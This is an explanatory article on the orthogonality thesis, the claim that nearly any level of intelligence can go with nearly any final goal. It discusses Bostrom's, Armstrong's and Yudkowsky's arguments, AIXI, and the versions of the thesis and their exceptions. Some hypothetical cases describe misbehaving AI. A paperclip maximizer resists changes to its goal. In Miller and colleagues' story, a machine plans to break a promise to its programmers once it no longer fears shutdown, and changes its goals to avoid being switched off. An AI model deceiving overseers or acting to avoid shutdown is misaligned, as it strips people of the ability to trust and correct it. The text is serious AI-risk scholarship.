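# The orthogonality thesis and the space of possible minds

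## What the thesis says and what its words mean

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have counting grains of sand as its only goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012. Writers on the risks of AI use it as a premise to argue that the builders of a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) cannot count on its intelligence to make it benevolent.

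The thesis responds to a belief many people find natural, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the thesis's chief defenders, held this belief in the 1990s. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sums up his view at the time as "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". He had built his own code of ethics by thinking, so it seemed obvious to him that more thinking would yield better ethics. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of his essays, he traced the mistake to an assumption he hadn't noticed he was making, that "should" was a kind of pure compulsion and any mind that derived a "should" would have to obey it.

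One reader replied to the 2008 essay by imagining a cow thinking the line about supermorality as it was being slaughtered. Another reader explained that a cow that saw how intelligence serves its interests might infer that a much greater intelligence would serve them better, yet humans eat cows. Yudkowsky thought the analogy superficial, and a third commenter objected that people will outlaw killing cows once they can grow steak without it. As that objection shows, the belief in supermorality is hard to dislodge by example, because a believer can always say that the intelligence in question is not yet high enough.

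Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* and calls the belief "surprisingly common". He cites András Kornai, who starts from a philosophical argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents, and Mark Waser, who holds that AIs with certain mild starting constraints will drift towards particular moralities. The belief is still current. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, an Arab News column of October 2026, Rafizadeh wonders whether the highest levels of intelligence favour kindness and cooperation, and remarks that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest. Armstrong's list of eminent scientists suggests otherwise, since it includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, whom he counts among the few who showed genuinely evil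 behaviour. Both men offer only a few impressions, all of them about humans.

The belief has two parts, that an agent will work out what is right and that it will then do it. The thesis bears mainly on the step from knowing to doing. An agent can be an excellent judge of what morality requires and have no interest in complying. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) granted that a superintelligence could surpass human thinkers in ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence, but held that its original motivations would be up to its designers.

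### The terms of Bostrom's statement

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then restated it without the geometry, saying that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". Most of these words limit the claim, and readers who skip them end up disputing a different one.

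**Intelligence** here means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It describes how well an agent finds ways to reach its goals, regardless of whether those goals are good. Armstrong would prefer the word "efficiency", and he asks only whether the agent can achieve its goals in general situations, however it works internally. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence similarly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) informally states Legg and Hutter's definition as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and notes that it applies equally to humans and machines. A program that plays superb chess but does nothing else has low intelligence by this definition.

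The thesis uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting and planning, but many philosophers require more than that for "rationality". John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) imagines a person who most wants to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational, whereas economists generally don't assess the desire and ask only whether the person's preferences are consistent and guide his actions. Bostrom's view is closer to the economists', but he also requires great skill at getting what one wants. He discusses a harder case from Derek Parfit, about a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is wholly indifferent to those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes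 no side, because the man may still predict and plan flawlessly, which is all the thesis means by intelligence.

A critic may object that so thin a definition settles the argument too easily. Anyone could instead reserve "intelligent" for agents with sensible goals, which would make a superintelligent sand-counter a contradiction in terms. Yudkowsky replies in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, that an agent able to build Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to capture its energy) has the same power over the world whether or not people call it intelligent. This seems right. The dispute is then over whether a strange goal must make an agent worse at predicting and planning, which is a question of fact, and the thesis is that it need not.

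A **final goal** is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a means to another goal. If a person works to earn money and wants the money in order to travel, travel is the more basic goal. The distinction matters because an observer may see a machine pursue almost nothing but instrumental goals and mistake them for final ones. Yudkowsky notes that a machine devoted to paperclips could do scientific research, or pretend to be nice, for as long as either helped it produce more paperclips.

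The concept of a goal is less clear than the definition suggests. Danaher remarks that Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence never seems to define it. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The concept fits humans badly. Bostrom observed in 2003 that people have so many competing drives and ideals that often nobody can say what their top goal is, and that they may not have one. The thesis is easiest to apply to a machine with an explicitly written goal, and some of the later disputes about it concern machines without one.

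The words **in principle**, "possible" and "could" make the thesis a claim about what can exist. Bostrom means logical possibility, and he adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knows how to build one. Yudkowsky describes the thesis as a statement about the design space of possible agents, which leaves open what researchers would want to build. It opposes views he calls inevitablist, such as that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival, or that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and come to value all sapient life. One possible agent that behaves otherwise is enough to refute such a view. The possible agents also include friendly ones, and Yudkowsky uses the thesis to support both the hope that people can build a nice AI and the warning that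 a botched attempt will not correct itself.

Armstrong reads the thesis only as the claim that, for a given goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. He does not try to show that a particular agent could freely change its intelligence or its goal without changing the other.

The phrase **more or less** allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom regards these constraints as weak and thinks the main idea still holds. Other authors have proposed weaker and stronger versions of the thesis.

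### Paperclips, sand and pi

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a highly intelligent agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom used it in the 2003 paper, nine years before he stated the thesis in its present form. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have "something completely arbitrary" as its sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Well-meaning programmers might build such a machine if they made a mistake in designing its goals. It would then turn the Earth, and later growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

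The example is deliberately trivial. According to the wiki article *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to give an AI the goal of making them and because this goal, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carries little emotional charge. Readers can therefore focus on the structure of the case. The machine bears no malice and makes no error of reasoning, but it is very good at achieving a goal that gives no weight to people.

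In 2012 Bostrom gave two other examples of goals a machine could have: counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely. He contrasted such a machine with an intelligent alien, which would presumably have evolved and so might well care about food, injury or offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

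Bostrom also claimed that an AI with a simple goal of this sort would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This may be true, but it does not follow from the orthogonality thesis. Two combinations of intelligence and goal can both be possible even if one is far harder to produce, and an argument about difficulty needs premises about how people build such systems.

### Hume on reason and desire

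The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume separated what a person believes from what a person wants. He held that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Two people may both believe it is about to rain, but one goes indoors while the other stays out because she wants her garden watered. Everitt and colleagues summarize this view as reason being the slave of passion. Reasoning can show people how to get what they want, but it cannot give them the desire. Hume also complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. If he was right about motivation, a machine could learn every fact, including moral facts, and still have no desire to act on them.

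This blocks an obvious objection to the thesis, which Danaher calls the motivating belief objection. Suppose that certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, for instance the belief that cruelty is wrong. Suppose also that greater intelligence brings more true beliefs. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then acquire the motivating ones, and some final goals would be closed to it. Hume's theory denies the opening premise. But philosophers still dispute that theory, and Bostrom did not want the thesis to stand or fall with it, so he described three ways in which the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong:

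- An agent might have standing desires so strong that they override whatever pull its beliefs exert. It would feel the force of a moral truth and make paperclips anyway.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could plan and predict superbly and never form them, perhaps because grasping moral facts takes some faculty that planning does not.
- A very intelligent system might have so alien a constitution that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. A theory about how beliefs motivate would then have no grip on it.

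Any one of these would be enough. Danaher, who has some sympathy with the objection, thinks some are stronger than others. A staunch moral realist (someone who holds that there are moral facts to discover) will answer that moral beliefs are the ones that override everything else. Danaher also has trouble imagining an AI without any counterpart to beliefs and desires. He thinks the appeal to missing beliefs is the hardest to defeat. Designers would presumably want their machines to believe true things, but Bostrom needs only the point that high intelligence does not guarantee true beliefs in the domain that matters here.

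Yudkowsky's argument relies even less on Hume. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and a machine can answer it without evaluating whether paperclips are worth having. He argues that a paperclip maximizer only has to answer questions of this kind. On this view, the machine never considers the value of life, so it does not disagree with humans about it.

### Two axes at right angles

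Bostrom's statement also suggests a graph, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and final goals on the vertical one, where each possible agent is a point. The paperclip maximizer is far to the right, at the height marked "paperclips". Less intelligent agents with the same goal are to its left, and equally intelligent agents with other goals, such as human welfare, are directly above or below it. According to the thesis, the graph has almost no gaps: for nearly every level of intelligence *i* and nearly every final goal *g*, there is a possible agent with both.

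The picture is helpful up to a point. Levels of intelligence can be ordered, at least roughly, from less to more, but goals have no such order. Nobody can say whether counting sand lies between computing pi and making paperclips, or how far apart any two of them are. Whoever draws the graph can list the goals in any sequence, so distances and areas on it carry no information. A table would be more accurate, with a column for each level of intelligence, a row for each goal and a possible agent in nearly every cell.

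In geometry, "orthogonal" means "at right angles", which suits the picture of intelligence and goals as two axes because one can move along either without moving along the other. Many readers take the word in a looser statistical sense, as "uncorrelated", which would make the thesis a claim about how often intelligent agents have one goal rather than another. Armstrong adds to the confusion by introducing the word with his list of scientists, whose ethics seem to vary independently of their intelligence, although the thesis he defends concerns only which agents can exist.

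Artificial agents can still be predictable if the thesis is true. Bostrom points out that if competent designers try to give a machine a particular goal, it will probably pursue that goal, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives. Both predictions depend on knowing the agent's origin. He also proposed a way to predict behaviour with almost no knowledge of an agent's final goals. It relies on a separate claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any end. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and neither thesis entails the other.

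Writers draw conclusions of different strength from the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong cautiously concludes that we can't presume an artificial agent will be moral just because it is highly intelligent. Everitt and colleagues write that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. The thesis supports this claim if "automatically" means "inevitably". But if they mean that such goals are unlikely to emerge in the machines people actually build, they need a further argument, because the thesis is only about which minds are possible.

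## Weaker and stronger versions, and the exceptions

"Possible" has several meanings, and the orthogonality thesis is stronger under some of them than others. A mind might be logically possible but need more computing power than the universe contains, or physically possible but beyond what human engineers could build. Defenders have argued for a version of the thesis in each of these senses, and an argument that refutes one version may not refute the others.

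### The basic form

With *i* for a level of intelligence, *g* for a final goal, *a* for a possible agent and ∃ for "there exists at least one", the basic thesis is:

(nearly all *i*) (nearly all *g*) (∃ *a*): *a* has intelligence *i* and final goal *g*

Because the agent comes last in the order, each pair of *i* and *g* may have a different agent. The formula does not require that any single design could take on every goal, let alone that every design could.

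Yudkowsky makes this point with AIXI-tl, a variant of AIXI, which is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No computer could run AIXI, but AIXI-tl has limits on running time and program length that make it computable in principle. An AIXI-tl agent can only care about direct functions of its sensory input, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make it care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world, because a fake that produced the same input would meet its goal equally well. So there are many goals that this powerful design cannot have, but this is consistent with the thesis as long as some other design can have them.

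A refutation would have to show that no design escapes the restriction. According to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that powerful agents with realistic computing resources could keep only some goals stable, though he does not think this is the most likely case. The stable goals might not include human-friendly ones, and perhaps would only be about the agents' own sense data.

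Isolated counterexamples don't refute the thesis, because it includes the word "nearly", but nobody has said how many would. It is also unclear which levels of intelligence the thesis excludes. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's entry, Christiano says Bostrom's "more or less any level" could be read as excluding the very highest levels, though he thinks Bostrom meant to exclude only low ones. Yudkowsky's own wording, "arbitrarily intelligent agents", makes no exception for the highest levels, which would include superintelligence.

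### Four versions in order of strength

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is free of contradiction | A proof that high intelligence excludes a large class of ordinary goals |
| Physical | An agent with nearly any such pairing could run in our universe | A large class of goals that no efficient real-world algorithm could have |
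| Buildable | If people can build a superintelligence, they can build one with nearly any goal | A large class of goals that every available method fails to produce |
| Strong form | Having a goal adds no difficulty to that of working out how to achieve it | A feasible goal that an agent would pursue less well for wanting it than for being paid |

The logical, physical and buildable versions go from weakest to strongest, since whatever people can build can run in our universe, and whatever can run there is logically possible. The strong form adds a claim about efficiency. It demands the most of the agent, but it does not imply the buildable version, because a simple and efficient design might exist that people could not produce with the methods they have for giving a machine its goals.

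**The logical version** is Bostrom's. He warns in a footnote that a possible goal may be hard to give a machine in practice, and this applies to friendly goals as well as to making paperclips. Finding that current training methods can't instil a certain goal would therefore not contradict him. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios based on the thesis "highly unrealistic", arguing that evolved intelligence is bound up with what an organism needs to survive. Even if that is true of everything that evolved, it doesn't settle whether some other kind of agent could have intelligence that isn't tied to survival needs.

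The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that nobody knows of a proof or physical law tying goals to intelligence from the claim that none exists. The first claim is trivial, but the second could turn out to be wrong, since any physical law, such as the one relating mass to gravity, would have seemed wildly improbable to someone guessing at it beforehand. A new physical law, however, would refute only the physical version of the thesis and the versions that depend on it. Refuting the logical version would require finding a contradiction.

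Yudkowsky also mentions an "ultraweak" form, which a sceptic might grant simply because there are so many possible minds. It holds that some of them want paperclips, just as some may believe that 2 + 2 = 5. This would be true even if all the minds that want paperclips were feeble or defective, so the ultraweak form is weaker than the logical version, which requires the paperclip maximizer to be intelligent.

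**The physical version** is harder to satisfy, because a real agent can't make up for a wasteful method with unlimited computing power. Armstrong requires only that the agent could exist in our world, whether or not anyone could build it. To deny this, a critic must hold that some goal has no efficient real-world algorithm. Armstrong points out that a human society with vast resources, a million years and every motive to design such an algorithm would then have to fail.

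**The buildable version** is the one Armstrong considers most vulnerable for superintelligent machines. People would probably build a superintelligence through a process such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, and that process might never produce a system with certain goals. He names two ways the version could fail. Under "Incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Under "Convergence", every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range humans have now. Incompleteness is enough to refute the version, but critics of the thesis often have Convergence in mind.

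Armstrong makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's goals could be, and does not claim to have proved that people could build agents with nearly any goal. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that this phrase reads more naturally as a claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to occur with any goal. But Armstrong's "could" suggests he meant only that intelligence rules out few goals.

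*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives an even more modest version, roughly that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. This could hold even if Incompleteness were true. If no method could produce a machine that cares about diamonds, intelligence would still not guarantee that a machine cares about people. This version may be enough for someone who wants only a warning against complacency.

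In **the strong form**, Yudkowsky claims that an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as one that makes them because aliens have promised it a fortune for each. Both agents would fail at some goals regardless of payment, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. These failures don't contradict the strong form, because the difficulty lies in the goal.

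The strong form would be false if wanting paperclips in itself made an agent less capable. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting them only if some defect kept it from reflecting on how pointless they are. An agent hired to make paperclips would not need the defect and could become far more intelligent. Yudkowsky also counts it against the strong form if an agent would have special trouble preserving its goal or designing a successor that shares it. If he instead treated every such obstacle as part of the goal's own difficulty, the thesis would be true by definition.

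In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky proposed to count orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the gap shrinks towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in orthogonality was much too high, even if the test required only 50% efficiency. One of his worries is that a large agent may have to work constantly to stop its internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, and that an agent that wanted only to spread its influence might avoid some of this work.

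Christiano did not think a small handicap would matter much. In his toy model, two projects compete to take over the world, and their productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A 5% disadvantage lowers a project's chance of being the more productive one from 50% to about 48%. The strong form could therefore fail his strict test without making paperclip maximizers, or friendly machines, much less likely in practice.

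### Goals that do not fit

Armstrong opens his defence by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He replaces it with the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and doesn't intrinsically refer to the agent's own intelligence. He mentions only high intelligence because it's always possible to make an agent less intelligent. He considers only which states are possible, not how long an agent could stay in them, partly because free variation over time would be hard to define.

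The complexity proviso excludes a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time it needs to check. Bostrom makes a similar exception for simple agents, which may lack the memory to store a goal or the processing power to integrate it with their decisions, and so may not be able to "have" it. He also points out that an agent may do better to delete part of its goal if that part takes a lot of storage and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. These exceptions don't weaken the thesis much, because a goal such as making paperclips takes only a few words to describe, and human values, however complicated, fit in a human brain.

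Armstrong's strangest exception comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement, called its Gödel statement, that it cannot prove. A stronger system can prove that statement but has an unprovable one of its own. The exception is a reasoner that works like such a system and wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. If it becomes more intelligent in order to succeed, that statement becomes its own Gödel statement, which it can't prove. Its goal is then to prove the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent being.

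Armstrong offers this as a motivation "mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence". It is a counterexample to the claim that an agent can always change its intelligence while keeping the same goal, but less clearly a counterexample to any claim about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. Armstrong notes in a footnote that an intelligence could have the goal of disproving a basic rule of classical logic, even though the task is impossible. By that standard, agents at many levels of intelligence could have the Gödel goal and fail at it.

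Another exception is Bostrom's agent that wants to be stupid. Armstrong doubts that it could have become intelligent in the first place. Bostrom treats the case as a constraint on minds that can modify themselves. If the agent couldn't modify itself, it could remain intelligent with its goal unmet. Here too, an agent can have both the intelligence and the goal, but might not keep both. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 9*, Bostrom kept this exception and the one for simple agents in his 2014 book. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined self-referential contradictions among other objections to the thesis and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive".

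Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. His thesis covers goals about results, and this goal also dictates the reasoning that leads to them.

So many exclusions may look suspicious. One commenter on Yudkowsky's entry raised circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders had told him that such preferences don't count as goals. He replied that if "goals" means whatever a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology, and if it means whatever nobody has yet excluded, more exclusions are likely to turn up. This is a fair warning against shrinking the set of goals whenever a counterexample appears. But someone answered that the arguments that rely on the thesis still work without circular preferences, because a friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer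 should both remain possible. An exception seems to seriously weaken the thesis only if it removes the kinds of goals people hope for or fear, and the exceptions so far have removed only odd ones.

### Agents that change their goals to suit others

One of Armstrong's excluded goals is to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. This agent has no interest in stupidity for its own sake, and its trouble comes from the company it keeps. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, build a more general challenge on the influence of other agents. (An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them.)

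They find Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" ambiguous because it doesn't specify the agent's environment. It could mean that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, which they call the strong thesis. Or it could mean that for nearly every pairing there is some environment in which it is possible, which they call the weak thesis. Their strong thesis is different from Yudkowsky's strong form, which concerns efficiency. They accept the weak thesis and offer counterexamples only to the strong one.

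In their main story, programmers have built a machine that cares only about paperclips, and they begin to fear it. The machine could promise to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would probably realize this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. This serves its old goal, because it can expect to make more paperclips if it stays switched on. Later, for similar reasons, it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing.

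A referee of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* asked why a machine that wants paperclips would change its goal if it could produce more of them by just acting differently. The paper answers that other agents sometimes respond to the goal itself. In one example, a villain can scan the machine's utility function and will destroy the machine unless the function changes, even if it behaves well. In another, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly hates any share below 80%, the other will probably let it have $80, but if both have this preference, neither gets anything. In these cases, an agent gains by changing its goal only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe what it wants.

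The authors see a conflict with orthogonality because smarter agents will probably understand game theory better and choose their modifications accordingly. An agent's goal would then depend on its intelligence. The effect varies with the environment:

- An agent far more powerful than all others has no need to please them and can keep its goal.
- An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes.
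- Among many evenly matched agents on the edge of survival, each may have to give up almost all of its original goal for one that wins allies and deters enemies. The survivors might even converge on nearly the same goal, though the authors stress that this is only a possibility.

Another referee objected that some agents could avoid these changes. Under updateless decision theory, an agent roughly follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It could therefore keep a promise that it would now do better to break, without first coming to value keeping promises for its own sake. The paper leaves this theory out of its analysis. The theory would weaken the examples about promises and threats, but an agent facing the villain with the scanner would still have to change its goal or be destroyed.

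If the counterexample works, it refutes the claim that nearly every pairing could last in every environment. Bostrom probably never meant this. His 2012 paper already listed "social signaling" among the reasons an agent might change its final goals, and suggested that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others would trust it. The counterexample does not refute Armstrong's restricted thesis either, since the pure paperclip maximizer existed before it rewrote itself. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their cases could equally count against the separate claim that agents will tend to preserve their final goals.

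The title of the January 2020 preprint by Miller and colleagues claimed a violation of "the Orthogonality Thesis". After a referee worried that readers would cite the paper to dismiss the risks of AI, they added the word "Strong" to the published title and a sentence to the abstract saying that nothing in their analysis weakens arguments about those risks. Their story supports that sentence, because the machine ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of its concern but still devotes enough resources to them to have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

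## Arguments that any goal can go with high intelligence

The simplest argument for the orthogonality thesis comes from decision theory, which treats an agent's beliefs and its preferences as separate inputs to a choice. An expected-utility maximizer, the theory's standard model of a rational agent, takes the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and the utility function U gives each outcome a score. The agent needs intelligence to think of actions and estimate probabilities, but its goal appears only in U. Replacing U therefore changes the agent's goal without changing its intelligence.

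Suppose a machine has a coil of steel wire and three plans for using it. It predicts that a paperclip press has an 80% chance of making 1,000 paperclips and a needle press has a 90% chance of making 500 needles. Otherwise, either press will jam and make nothing. Dividing the wire between two hand tools is certain to yield 300 paperclips and 200 needles. The table gives each plan's expected score under three utility functions.

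| Plan | Score counts paperclips | Score counts needles | Score counts pairs (one of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip press | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Needle press | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| Divide the wire | 300 | 200 | 200 |

Suppose three machines make identical predictions and compare the same plans for using a supply of wire. They choose different plans because they count different things. The machine that counts paperclips sends the wire to a paperclip press, the one that counts needles sends it to a needle press, and the one that counts pairs of one paperclip and one needle divides it between the two.

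Armstrong says the thesis is "trivially true" of a machine if programmers write its utility function into it in this way. But many agents, including humans and neural networks, don't work like this. An economist can describe a person's preferences with a utility function, but the person doesn't contain a separate utility function that someone could replace.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a related objection, that classical decision theory assumes knowledge and values are separate. The argument would be circular if it concluded that every intelligent agent has a separable goal. But the thesis needs only one suitable agent for each goal, so a design that keeps knowledge and values separate is enough, as long as it can be highly intelligent. The machine with the wire doesn't show that such a design can be highly intelligent, because it starts with a complete list of plans and probabilities.

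### AIXI and its reward signal

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, starts with no such list and has to learn what kind of world it is in. In condensed form, it follows the policy π with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ)

Each *q* is a computer program that might be producing everything the agent observes, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The sum runs over all programs that fit the observations so far. Shorter programs count for more, and a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. The terms *r*ₖ to *r*ₘ are the rewards the agent would receive from now until the end of its life if *q* were its environment and it followed π. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) claims that AIXI can interact with any computable environment. AIXI has to assume that its true environment is among those it considers, but *On the Computability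 of AIXI* (2015) calls this a rather weak assumption because AIXI considers so many environments.

The goal enters AIXI's formula only through the rewards. Armstrong proposes pairing any measurable goal with a reward signal. AIXI connected to a paperclip counter will act to raise the paperclip count, and it will use the same calculation to raise the needle count if it is connected to a needle counter instead. Armstrong concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems true in this extreme theoretical case.

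A draft of Armstrong's paper went further and claimed that such methods work for any utility function. One commenter objected that this was false because AIXI can maximize only functions of its sensory data. Armstrong thanked the commenter, and the published version refers to reward signals instead. This is a large difference, which *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) illustrates by comparing an agent of this kind to a person who cares about perceiving their family and friends but not about the people themselves. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. This adds many goals, but the agent still scores only the history of its own actions and perceptions.

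Armstrong also describes an agent without this limitation. A supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent understanding of physics, predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside. Someone would still have to define a paperclip in physical terms. Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle issues and sets them aside. With that reservation, the replaceable goal is a good argument for the logical version of the thesis, because it describes highly intelligent agents with many different goals without apparent contradiction.

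### The unlimited designer

Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no procedure can tell in general which of them will ever finish. At each step, its computable variant, AIXI-tl, searches by brute force through every program within its limits, according to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). But there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, far too many for any physical machine to try. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier between AIXI and its environment that only sensory data and actions can cross, whereas a real machine is a physical object that its environment can affect.

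Armstrong replies with a thought experiment about an unlimited designer:

1. An AIXI-like being with unlimited resources could have goal G.
2. To achieve G in our world, it could design and train an AI able to exist here.
3. The best such AI would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G.

The designer in Armstrong's thought experiment can be impossible, because the argument only requires the design to be possible. The weak step is the last one, which assumes that the designer would succeed. Even an unlimited designer can't find a design that doesn't exist. If every efficient real-world agent had to care most about its own survival, the designer could produce only a mediocre paperclip maximizer or an efficient agent that cares most about survival and makes paperclips under threat. Armstrong claims only that the AI can exist if the designer can succeed. The thought experiment therefore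 supports the physical version of the thesis only for readers who already find it unbelievable that the designer would fail.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* suggests that a practical system would replace brute force with shortcuts that work especially well for the rewards and environments that matter to the agent. A critic could argue that good shortcuts may exist for some goals and not for others. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows of a reason why agents that maximize worthwhile happiness should have efficient versions while paperclip maximizers don't. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks only benevolent goals can be pursued efficiently, but it doesn't show that efficient versions of both agents exist.

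### What a denier must accept

Armstrong then lists seven things that a person must assert about some goal G in order to deny the thesis. He thinks they all follow from the first and serve to show how strong it is. Most of them do follow:

| Claim about goal G | Does it follow from the denial? |
|---|---|
| No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G | This is the denial itself |
| A being with goal G and unlimited resources would fail to design such an algorithm | Yes |
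| A highly motivated human society would fail to design one in a million years | Yes |
| A highly motivated human society with vast resources could not achieve G | Only with a further premise |
| The same is true of any alien society | Yes for designing the algorithm; for achieving G, only with a further premise |
| No reinforcement learning could train an efficient intelligence to follow G | Yes, if "follow" means having G as a final goal |
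| No evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient intelligence that follows G | Yes, on the same reading |

The exception is the claim that a human society could not achieve G. A society might fill the world with paperclips because someone threatened it, while its members still cared most about staying alive. Such a society would not be an efficient agent with paperclips as its final goal, so someone who denies the orthogonality thesis could accept that it is possible. To rule out this reply, Armstrong needs the premise that anyone who can pursue a goal for some other reason could also pursue it for its own sake.

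The list is also less damaging to the denial than its length suggests. If the first claim entails another, the other must be at least as probable, so it doesn't make the denial harder to believe the way an independent assumption would. One commenter on Armstrong's draft made a similar point on the denier's behalf, arguing that all the conditions follow if most goals have a hidden inconsistency as serious as that of the wish to be stupider. The list is still useful as a test, because anyone who is confident that a society with a million years and every incentive would succeed has to reject the denial.

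Armstrong illustrates that incentive in a footnote. A powerful and truthful being demands an algorithm with goal G, promises great rewards for success and destruction for failure, and adds that nobody will ever use the algorithm. These conditions remove any moral reason not to try. The same commenter also complained that human societies would accept very few goals as their own long-term aims, which makes the items about societies evidence against the thesis. The footnote does not address this complaint.

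Someone else objected that the seven claims look extraordinary when made about one goal chosen at random, but someone who denies the thesis asserts only that *some* goal satisfies them. Similarly, any one of a million lottery tickets is very unlikely to win, but one of them will. This objection would be serious if the thesis covered every goal. Since the thesis covers "more or less any" goal, a denier needs a large class of goals to satisfy the claims, so the argument keeps most of its strength.

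Armstrong has a further argument about superintelligent machines that people could build. It relies on an Oracle, his term for a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, including questions about the consequences of different actions. Someone could connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G. Together, they would form a superintelligence with goal G. The Oracle would probably have to suggest plans as well, because a human-level AI might not think of the best options to ask about. Even so, anyone who denies that people could build a superintelligence with any goal must explain why nobody could make this combination work.

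He gives a second list of claims that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accept. It includes the impossibility of Oracles and ends with the claim that superintelligent AIs "simply cannot be controlled". That last claim doesn't follow from denying the thesis, because a person could believe that engineers can reliably make a superintelligence care about human welfare but can't make one care about paperclips.

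### The aliens who pay for paperclips

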